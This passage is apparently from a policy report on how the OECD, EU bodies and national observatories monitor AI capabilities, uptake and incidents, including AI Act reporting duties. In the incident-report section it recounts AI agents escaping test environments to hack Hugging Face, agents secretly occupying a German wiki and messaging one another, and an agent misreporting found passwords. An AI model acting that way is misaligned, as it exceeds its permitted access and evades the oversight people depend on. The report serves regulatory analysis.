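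Other international bodies have had trouble keeping up. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, began as a yearly publication. Its team then added shorter "Key Updates" between editions and explained why in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When the first report came out, reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain, but by the first update millions of people were using them every day.

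### The exposure measure: old ratings in a new index

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a paper dated 26 May 2026, uses the indicators to estimate which occupations AI could affect over the next five to ten years. The OECD had presented a database linking the indicators to occupations, with some early findings, on 1 April in a conference session called *AI's Implications for work*.

The measure compares what an occupation requires on each of the nine scales with what AI can do. If a job needs level 4 in problem solving and AI is at level 2, AI is two levels short on that scale. An overall "capability gap" summarises these distances, and a small gap means high exposure. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports results for roughly 900 occupations. Office and administrative jobs have a gap of 0.8, with billing clerks and data entry keyers at or near zero. Production jobs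 follow at 2.0 and sales at 2.6, while legal and teaching jobs are at 5.8 and community and social services at 6.4. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD does not offer these figures as a forecast of job losses, which would also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices.

In the paper's abstract, the OECD refers to "current AI capabilities" without dating the ratings. The ratings are most probably from November 2024, because the OECD does not seem to have published any others. If so, they were already 18 months old when the index was published, and a reader who saw only the publication date would have no reason to suspect this.

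InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, high exposure would extend well beyond clerical work to computing and mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. An updated rating would show whether the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 should be rated one level higher. Without one, a labour ministry might plan retraining for clerks and overlook programmers.

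### Two instruments that don't rate models

The OECD runs two other instruments that are easy to mistake for monitors of AI capability because of their names or purposes. The OECD.AI Index, published on 19 February 2026, measures "national AI capabilities", the same kind of national strength that Stanford's index compares. According to the foreword to its technical paper, it combines 28 indicators to compare how far countries have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI. The indicators cover research investment, the conditions for AI businesses, regulation, skills and international co-operation.

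The Hiroshima reporting framework does involve the companies that build advanced models. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, adopted a code of conduct for these developers in 2023, and the OECD created a voluntary form for them to describe how they manage risk. Karamanli records that the OECD analysed the first twenty submissions and launched a revised form in May 2026. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce presents its participation as good for business, which suggests one reason companies might submit reports without a legal duty to do so.

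Under the framework, companies describe their practices, such as how they identify and reduce risks, so that readers can compare developers. A company might report that it tests its models for hacking skills before release. This helps a regulator judge whether the company has a sensible process, but it can't replace the test results. If a test found something alarming, the company could leave its description of the process unchanged and still be accurate.

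## European and national AI observatories: uptake, investment and work

The OECD's capability indicators rate what AI can do, but governments set up most European and national observatories to find out who uses AI, who pays for it and how it affects jobs.

### AI Watch: mapping firms and rating technologies

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran AI Watch from 2018 to 2022. According to the Commission's *AI Watch* page, its mandate covered the EU's industrial and research capacity in AI, the policies of its member states, the uptake and technical development of AI, and its impact. Governments were then writing their first AI strategies, and their data on industry and research were often incomplete or impossible to compare across countries.

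Much of the work was mapping. According to the European Commission, researchers identified the main AI players worldwide, recorded their locations and their research or business activities, and studied the networks between them. They also estimated AI investment in Europe and calculated the EU's share of the robotics market over ten years.

A map like this can show a ministry whether German robotics firms work with French universities, but it is a poor guide to which organisation has the most capable model. If a map ranked organisations by patents and papers, a large car maker would rank above a secretive laboratory with 200 staff, even if the laboratory had just trained a model that could break into corporate networks. Investment totals have a similar weakness, because they count a euro spent on a call-centre chatbot the same as a euro spent on training a frontier model.

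AI Watch came closest to measuring capability when it rated the maturity of AI technologies. Engineers describe maturity with "technology readiness levels", a nine-step scale that began at NASA. At level 1 someone has observed the basic principle, and at level 9 the technology has been proven in ordinary operation. Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo (2020) applied the scale to a variety of AI technologies in *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "we even underestimate what various technologies in AI are capable of today", and that many supposed breakthroughs were only a much-cited paper or a good score on one benchmark.

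Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' main addition to the readiness scale was generality. To take an invented example, a program that reads printed invoices from one supplier may be at level 9, while one that reads any document in any handwriting may be at level 4, so document reading has no single readiness level. The team charted generality against readiness and found that narrow technologies could reach high levels while general ones lagged far behind. They also used changes in the charts over time to forecast short-term and medium-term trends. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) returned to the subject two years later in *AI Watch*.

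This was a promising way to notice change, because the big change over the following years was that AI became more general. Language models became fairly good at thousands of tasks that had previously needed separate programs, which would have raised the curve at the general end of one of these charts. But the charts need regular updates to show such changes, and AI Watch stopped operating in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Readiness levels also depend on reliability, so they can understate the risk of misuse for the same reason as the OECD's ratings.

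The end of AI Watch was easy to miss. The Commission still has the project's dashboards online, with a note that the data date from 2020. The 2023 and 2025 reviews that disagreed about its live data both came out after the project had closed. An official who followed either review could have ended up using data on European AI from two years before ChatGPT.

The Joint Research Centre now presents its AI research through a Scientific AI Hub. According to the European Commission's *AI uptake* page, the hub uses AI Watch's methods to map firms, research and investment, and to follow how sectors such as education adopt AI.

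### The European AI Observatory

In October 2025 the Commission announced a new observatory. It was part of the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a plan to speed up the use of AI in European industry and public services with around €1 billion from existing funding programmes. The strategy gives the Observatory several tasks:

- develop indicators of AI's impact in each sector that the strategy covers, such as healthcare, robotics, manufacturing and defence;
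- monitor trends in AI and the changes they may bring to the labour market;
- supply the monitoring on which the Commission will base a proposed target for public and private investment in AI;
- help to organise discussions with each sector.

The Observatory would take much of its data from others, including Eurostat (the EU's statistics office) and the member states. The Commission had worked out a method with the OECD for measuring investment. The Western Balkans Info Hub's *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance* reported that the Observatory would begin with these investment figures.

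The Commission planned to set up the Observatory in the second quarter of 2026, according to *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington. It is unclear whether that happened. The Commission's announcement *Commission launches the Apply AI Alliance to shape European AI policies* refers to the Observatory as already "established", but another Commission page calls it "upcoming". The latest mention is in a news list, apparently from between late July and mid-October 2026, where the Commission calls it "a new initiative". The Commission's press release of 16 November for the strategy's first anniversary, *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*, covers a summit, an award for start-ups and a month of events, but doesn't mention the Observatory.

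By late November 2026 the Observatory had apparently published no indicator, dashboard or report. The Commission has therefore had no working observatory dedicated to AI for about four years, almost the whole period since ChatGPT came out.

Even when fully operational, the Observatory would be a slow way to learn of a dangerous new capability. Suppose a new model could break into hospital networks without human help. The Observatory's health indicators would show how many hospitals used AI, not how many had been attacked, and would change only after hospitals had bought AI products and a statistics office had surveyed them.

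The discussions with each sector might work better, since a hospital could describe an attack directly. The European Commission says its departments hold these workshops once a year and pass the results to the EU AI Office, which presents possible measures at an annual gathering. A hospital attacked a month after the workshop would have to wait eleven months for the next one or find another channel. The model's developer might not attend either. Participants sign up to a catalogue open only to organisations headquartered in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and most developers of frontier models are American or Chinese. Banks would have to wait longer, because the strategy mentions finance only as a sector the Commission could add in future.

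This reflects the job the Commission gave the Observatory, which is to "monitor and boost the uptake of AI in key sectors". The Commission left the supervision of the most advanced models to the AI Office. But combining monitoring with boosting is likely to affect how people read the results. If the share of hospitals that use AI doubles, the strategy's managers will have met their goal, but a health regulator may wonder how many hospitals now depend on untested software.

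The Observatory is likely to build on sector studies like the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines AI uptake in agriculture, health, manufacturing and mobility through literature reviews, interviews and workshops. The European Commission used this assessment as a baseline for its own workshops. Interviews can show why a hospital hasn't bought an AI system, but interviewees can only discuss systems they have come across.

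### National observatories

National observatories differ mainly in who runs them and whether they collect their own data. Those in Germany, Brazil, Italy and the Netherlands cover most of this variation. The Dutch one is unusual because a regulator, the data protection authority, does the monitoring and publishes its findings in a periodic report on the risks of AI and algorithms.

| Country | Run by | Mandate | Data | Schedule |
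|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Labour ministry | AI's effects on work and society | Studies, surveys, expert discussions | Irregular |
| Brazil | NIC.br, which manages the .br internet domain | AI in Brazil and the national AI strategy | Surveys of firms, households and public services; research data | Follows the surveys |
| Italy | Labour ministry | AI's effects on jobs, and the sectors most affected | Not fixed by law | Not fixed by law |
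| Netherlands | Data protection authority | Risks of AI and algorithms to people and their rights | Own tests, incidents, contact with other regulators | Twice a year |

Germany's labour ministry opened its Observatory for AI in Work and Society in 2020, and AI Watch counted it among its partners. The ministry also supported OECD surveys of about 5,300 workers and 2,000 firms in manufacturing and finance, in seven countries including Germany. About four in five of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. The interviews took place in early 2022 and the results came out in March 2023. ChatGPT came out in between, so the findings German officials could read on publication described workers' experience of AI before its release.

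Brazil's observatory, OBIA, relies on surveys by Cetic.br, a research centre that belongs to NIC.br. Cetic.br found that 13% of Brazilian firms with at least ten employees used AI in both 2021 and 2023, although OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The figures alone don't show whether firms' use of AI really changed little or whether employees were using chatbots without telling the manager who answered the questionnaire. If use did change little, that would be a useful warning against expecting new models to transform an economy within a year.

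Italy created its observatory through its AI law of September 2025. The labour minister chairs it, and its tasks are to draw up a strategy for AI at work, monitor the labour market and identify the sectors that AI will affect most. The law left the observatory's membership and working methods to a later decree and barred any extra cost to the state. Without new funding, the observatory will probably have to depend on figures that others already collect.

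The Dutch data protection authority began its reports in July 2023. For the February 2025 edition, it tested nine popular chatbot apps that people use for companionship or mental health support. Many gave crude or harmful answers, and they hardly ever referred users in crisis to professional help. The authority had to test the apps to learn that they handled a suicidal user badly, because a survey of how many Dutch people used them would not have shown this.

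The authority sometimes issues warnings between its regular reports. About a week before the parliamentary election of October 2025, it warned that chatbots gave distorted voting advice. It had tested four chatbots, and in more than half of cases they put one of the same two parties first, whatever the voter's views.

The Dutch authority is a regulator, so it can act on its own findings. It fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building an illegal database of faces. But its power to fine comes mainly from data protection law. If a chatbot gave terrible advice to a person in crisis but handled that person's data lawfully, the authority might be able to do little more than publish a warning. It also tests products that are already on sale, for skills that matter to consumers, and has no programme for testing whether an unreleased model can do things like hack a bank.

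### What a survey of uptake can register

Eurostat's yearly survey of firms is the main source on uptake in Europe. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) summarises the latest results. Among firms with at least ten employees, 8.1% used AI in 2023 and 20% in 2025, when the share was 42% in Denmark and 16.4% in Italy. About a third of people in the EU had recently used generative AI.

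These surveys are slow to capture changes even in uptake, which they are designed to measure. The Apply AI Strategy, published in October 2025 to increase uptake, gave the share of businesses using AI as 13.5%, the result for 2024. The actual share was by then about 20%, so the strategy understated uptake by about a third.

Surveys of uptake can reveal risks that no test of a model will show, such as dependence on a few suppliers. Suppose a country's hospitals use 40 AI products for sorting urgent cases, and 30 of these run on the same model. If an update makes the model worse at recognising strokes, most of the country's hospitals will have the same problem at the same time. An institute that tested the model might find the fault, but only somebody who had asked the hospitals about their suppliers would know how many it affected. Most surveys cover whether a firm uses AI, and sometimes what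 for, but not who supplies it.

Surveys can also find AI in places where mistakes have serious consequences. AI Watch's 2022 report on the public sector drew on an inventory of nearly 700 cases in which European public bodies used AI or planned to. A regulator can search such an inventory for systems that help decide on benefits or police patrols. This is useful even if the technology is old and its capabilities are well known, because a weak model in a welfare office can do more harm than a more capable one used for marketing.

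Business surveys can miss a new ability that few people use. For example, a developer might give 100 European firms early access to a model with exceptional hacking skills. The EU has roughly 1.5 million firms with at least ten employees, so a survey of 150,000 of them would reach about ten of the 100. The share of firms with access would be 0.007%, which any published table would round to zero.

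Eurostat's questionnaire asks firms about broad types of technology, such as software that recognises speech or generates text, so even a bigger sample wouldn't reveal a new ability within one of these types. A firm that used a simple chatbot last year and uses an agent that can take over a server this year will tick the same box both times. To measure the new ability, statisticians would first have to learn of it from somebody else, write a question about it and wait for the next survey round. The sample also excludes the users who worry regulators most, such as criminal groups.

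### Whether to watch uptake or capability

How serious this weakness is depends on what sets the pace of AI's effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change will determine this pace more than capability will. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that buys a better model still has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

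Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as a precedent for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factory owners gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the factory floor around electric power, which took decades. Someone monitoring electricity in 1900 would have learned more about its coming effects from factory layouts than from the power of the best generator.

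If this is right, uptake data should be central to AI monitoring, and test scores may mislead. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Tests mostly use checkable tasks because those are easy to mark. A minister who follows the scores could therefore expect changes in ordinary work many years too early.

Some harms, however, need only a few capable users. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The attacks did not require hospitals or factories to reorganise their work around AI, and a survey of uptake would have counted the group as one user at most.

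But attackers also face practical obstacles. The group got into only a few of its targets, and the agent sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can also point out that the damage depends on the defenders. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If waterworks and banks fix their software within days, a gain in hacking ability does much less harm than if they take a year.

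This is a good argument for watching organisations, but not for the surveys that observatories now run. To measure resilience, a regulator would ask how quickly a waterworks installs security updates, whether it can run its pumps by hand, and whether it uses AI to look for flaws in its own systems. The regulator could learn almost nothing about these things from whether the waterworks "uses AI". The regulator would also need to track how attackers' tools were improving, since an update schedule that was safe last year may be too slow now.

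The value of uptake data depends on how many people must use a capability before it does serious harm. The case for it is strong for unemployment, because millions of people would have to use AI first and a yearly survey will show the change while there is still time to respond. Test scores, by contrast, have a poor record of predicting what happens to jobs. But one user may be enough to do serious harm through hacking or with help making a biological weapon. Very few users may also be enough in the case of AI that does AI research, a prospect that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously. It would begin inside a handful of companies, and Europe's uptake figures would not change.

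### Monitoring AI after release

Both sides of this dispute have reason to want better evidence of how people use AI once it is on the market. Surveys rely on firms and individuals to report their own use. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) point out in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* that only AI providers can gather reliable data on actual use, and that providers benefit more from the impression that AI at work is inevitable than from transparency.

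Their proposals come from a workshop of economists, civil servants and civil society groups in Brussels in June 2026. The participants chose four indicators as the most urgent: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, AI-driven changes in how firms are structured, and the share of national income that goes to workers. Junior vacancies are a sensible choice for early warning because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anybody. Participants also warned against treating an occupation's exposure to AI as a measure of future job losses, a mistake that readers of the OECD's exposure measure could easily make.

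Goodger and Wierzbicka want the EU to oblige AI companies to give researchers access to usage data, so that researchers can check what the companies report about themselves. They want the Commission's employment department to do the work in cooperation with the AI Office, and to publish live dashboards instead of infrequent reports. They were asking for this in October 2026, a year after the Commission had promised an observatory to monitor the labour market, which suggests that the promise had produced little by then. The Commission has also committed to an expert group on AI and jobs, which is to look for better tools for "monitoring, early warning, foresight and anticipation".

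In November 2026, members of the European Parliament proposed another observatory, inside the Parliament itself. According to *MEPs propose an Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it would help parliamentary committees assess AI laws after they take effect and analyse AI's impact. Like the Italian observatory, it is supposed to cost nothing extra. Legislators would gain their own analysts, but the proposal doesn't seem to include a new source of data.

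*The role of governments in increasing interconnected post-deployment monitoring of AI* (2024), by Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop, proposes a wider scheme for monitoring AI after release. They argue that governments need to connect information about how companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. In the hospital example above, the first kind of information would show that 30 of the 40 products share a model, the second how often doctors follow its advice, and the third how many strokes are missed. Each is much less useful alone, because a rise in missed strokes at one hospital looks like bad luck until somebody can see the same rise at other hospitals using the model.

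Usage data can also reveal rare uses, which surveys can't. Anthropic found the espionage group by looking at activity on its own service, where a single account that scans dozens of networks stands out however few such accounts exist. But regulators would not necessarily learn of such a case if companies only had to share usage statistics, because one dangerous account would be as hard to spot in the shares of conversations about programming, law or cooking as in a survey. Regulators would have to require companies separately to report serious misuse, and companies would have to look for it. Giving regulators more detailed access would raise privacy problems, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages.

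Open-weight models are harder to monitor after release because the developer has no record of what people do with copies they run on their own computers. Monitoring therefore works best for models that companies keep on their own servers, where they can also close accounts. A government has to find out what an open-weight model can do before the developer publishes it, or it may first learn of a dangerous ability from people who have been harmed.

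## The EU AI Office: what the law requires developers to report

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies that build the most advanced AI models to report to the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the Act. Observatories can't require such reports.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Any company that offers one in the EU has duties under the Act. For most companies, these include keeping technical documentation ready for the Office. Developers of systemic-risk models, roughly the most capable ones, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

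The Act sets few deadlines and leaves the content of most reports open. Independent experts filled in the details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused in 2025, so the Code's deadlines did not apply to it.

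| Route | What the Office learns | Deadline | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold notification | That a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of computing | Two weeks | Every developer of such a model |
| Model report | Test results, risks and safeguards | By the model's release | Signatories |
| Incident report | What went wrong and how the developer responded | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | All developers of systemic-risk models; the fixed deadlines apply only to signatories |
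| Information request | Whatever the Commission asks for | Set in the request | All developers of general-purpose models |
| Evaluation | Results of the Office's own tests | None | All developers of general-purpose models |

People can also give the AI Office information voluntarily. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer whose employer was hiding a dangerous test result could use the whistleblower tool at any time.

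### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model is a systemic-risk model if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, which gives the factor of six.

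- With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model falls below the threshold.
- With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it takes 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The model is almost four times above it.

These figures match two of the Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. The smaller one would have crossed the threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

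A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Companies plan their computing before a large training run, so the notice can arrive months before the release. A developer may argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The Office gets this notice earlier than governments get almost any other warning, but it learns only that a large model is coming. Nobody knows at that point whether the model will be good at hacking.

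### Gains that the count leaves out

A developer can improve a model a great deal without adding much to its training count, for example by letting it compute for longer when somebody uses it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer, and a hundred times as many if it first reasons for 100,000 tokens. The longer attempt may find a software flaw that the shorter one misses, but the training count is 6.3 × 10²⁴ in both cases. The count also stays the same if the developer connects the model to hacking tools or runs a hundred copies against one target.

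More efficient designs have a similar effect. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it on V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 also counts, but it was probably far too small to make up the difference.

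The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The Act's criteria include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results, how autonomously it works, which tools it can use and how many users it has. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having wide reach. If a 70-billion-parameter model could break into company networks without help, the Commission could designate it because of that ability.

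But the Commission would first have to find out about the skill. Until it designates the model, the developer has no duty to send a threshold notice, a model report or an incident report. The information would have to come from published tests, a tip or the Office's own questions, and the first two depend on somebody outside the Office noticing the skill.

### Model reports and the four named risks

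Signatories send the Office a model report by the time they release a systemic-risk model. They can have up to 15 more working days if they submit an interim report and the Office believes they are acting in good faith. The report describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think their earlier conclusions no longer hold. The updates matter because a new checkpoint can gain a skill without any new threshold notice.

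If a signatory's new model did far better on hacking tests than its predecessor, the signatory would have to include the result in its model report, even if the press had not covered it. But the Office might learn of the result late. If the signatory got it in January and released the model in May, the report could arrive four months after the result. If the signatory used the model only internally, there might be no release to trigger a report.

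The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must assess for every such model:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*: the model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the result much worse.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
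- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers.

A company that knows the Office expects hacking results will have hacking tests ready before each release. Signatories have to identify other risks themselves and decide which are systemic. Terrible advice to one lonely person doesn't fit the Code's description of harmful manipulation, so a developer may have nothing to report on how its model treats suicidal users, even though the Dutch data protection authority found serious failures when it tested companion apps.

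The list does cover some capabilities that the OECD's indicators would register very late. Its loss of control heading includes AI that creates or improves other AI on its own. The reports therefore cover the trend that worried the British institute in November, companies using AI to build their next models. The Office's scientific advisers follow the same headings. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they planned their first work in November 2026 around cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control, along with evaluation methods.

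### Incident reports

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model;
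- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 tested these rules. In July the company confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

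In May, OpenAI's models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has admitted OpenAI never submitted the required report.

The third incident was the hijacking of the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes agents that occupied the dormant site for two months in the spring, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It also filed a report with the Commission, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the Office knew before the public did.

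OpenAI may not have missed a fixed deadline, because it isn't clear that one applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode doesn't fit cleanly as either a security breach or serious harm. Nobody died and no power station failed, but a regulator concerned about loss of control would want to know about agents that coordinate for weeks on a site their developer isn't watching. The EU's rules still go further than American ones, since the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events, as the campaigner Tyler Johnston told Fortune (2026).

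### What changed on 2 August 2026

Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

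The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, seems not to have changed these reporting duties. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Regulators will have to wait longer for reports on high-risk hiring software, but the timetable for frontier models did not change.

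The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring such a request only after sending a second one that also goes unanswered.

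Most of these questions are about how a company works. A developer could describe excellent security and generous access for testers without revealing that its newest model had learned to hack. The requests that followed in October were more specific. According to the European Commission, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Both had already volunteered documents, but the Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

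The Office can gather its own evidence by evaluating a model, either to investigate a systemic risk or to check whether the developer is obeying the Act when documents don't settle the question. It can use the same interface as paying programmers or ask for deeper access, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any evaluation under this power.

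### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years, can also issue warnings. The Commission names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Other members include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and José Hernández-Orallo, who helped rate the readiness of AI technologies for AI Watch. Members are not allowed to work for an AI developer.

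The panel's main tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The second ground allows the panel to flag a capable model that used too little computing to trigger a notice. An alert must name a contact at the developer and state the facts and the panel's reasons.

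The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down the procedure. If the experts suspected that a model could hack water utilities and wanted to see the developer's own test results first, it would go like this:

1. The member in charge of the task, the rapporteur, gets the support of a third of the panel, which is 20 of 60 members, to ask the Office for help.
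2. The Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, bearing trade secrets in mind.
3. If it agrees, the Commission can ask the developer for the documents. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them, and only for a limited time.
4. A majority of the panel, at least 31 members, votes for an alert.
5. The Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers or close the alert.

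The Office's two decisions can take four weeks, not counting the vote and the developer's time to reply. The two-week limits also start only when a request or alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. The limit on access is awkward too, because at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for the alert would not have read the developer's documents and would have to trust three colleagues who had signed a confidentiality declaration. The panel can move faster if it relies on public evidence, because it may then go straight to the vote.

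The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. Neither the Commission's account of the 23 November meeting nor its page about the panel mentions one. An alert could have gone unpublished, however, because the regulation's list of documents for publication does not include alerts. The panel has still had some influence. After holding a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and self-improving AI, it supplied questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

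Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on experts' alerts starting in August 2025, while its other powers were not yet in force. But it did not appoint the experts until ten months into that period, so for most of it nobody could issue alerts.

### Whether the Office can check what it receives

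In June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who doubted the EU's technical capacity after revelations about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model to which the EU was seeking access. Pisonero Hernández records the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen also said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds and that the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than twice as many technical staff.

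The Commission has advertised 40 contract posts in two of the Office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate to advise on testing. Benifei told Soares that the Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

A small staff matters more because developers do most of the testing. They choose many of the tasks, decide how hard to push the model and write up the results. A company that gives its model ten minutes on each hacking task may honestly report a low score, while attackers could let the same model work for a week. To limit this problem, the Code calls for outside evaluators, but it allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a suitable one. The Commission also points out that the Office can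 evaluate models itself. The law does give it that power, but this offers little reassurance until the Office uses it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which makes it hard to apply to a model not yet on sale. The Commission says the duties cover the "entire lifecycle" of a model, from its large training run onward. The notification rule supports the Commission's reading, since a developer may have to give notice long before a release. It is less clear that the Office could order changes to an unreleased model, which matters because the summer's escapes happened during tests.

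The Commission rejects the idea that it needs new powers. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and raised the possibility of recalling models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Another Commission official was gentler, telling Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. A cooperative company may well share more than the law requires, but the Office was dissatisfied with the documents it got from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that dialogue has limits.

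Very little of what the Office learns reaches anyone else. Signatories submit their model reports in confidence and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce a risk. The Commission says it must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Developers would probably also write less candidly for a public audience. The Office has published work on method, such as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report on how qualified and independent outside testers should be. It has apparently published no test results of its own and no overview of what the model reports contain.

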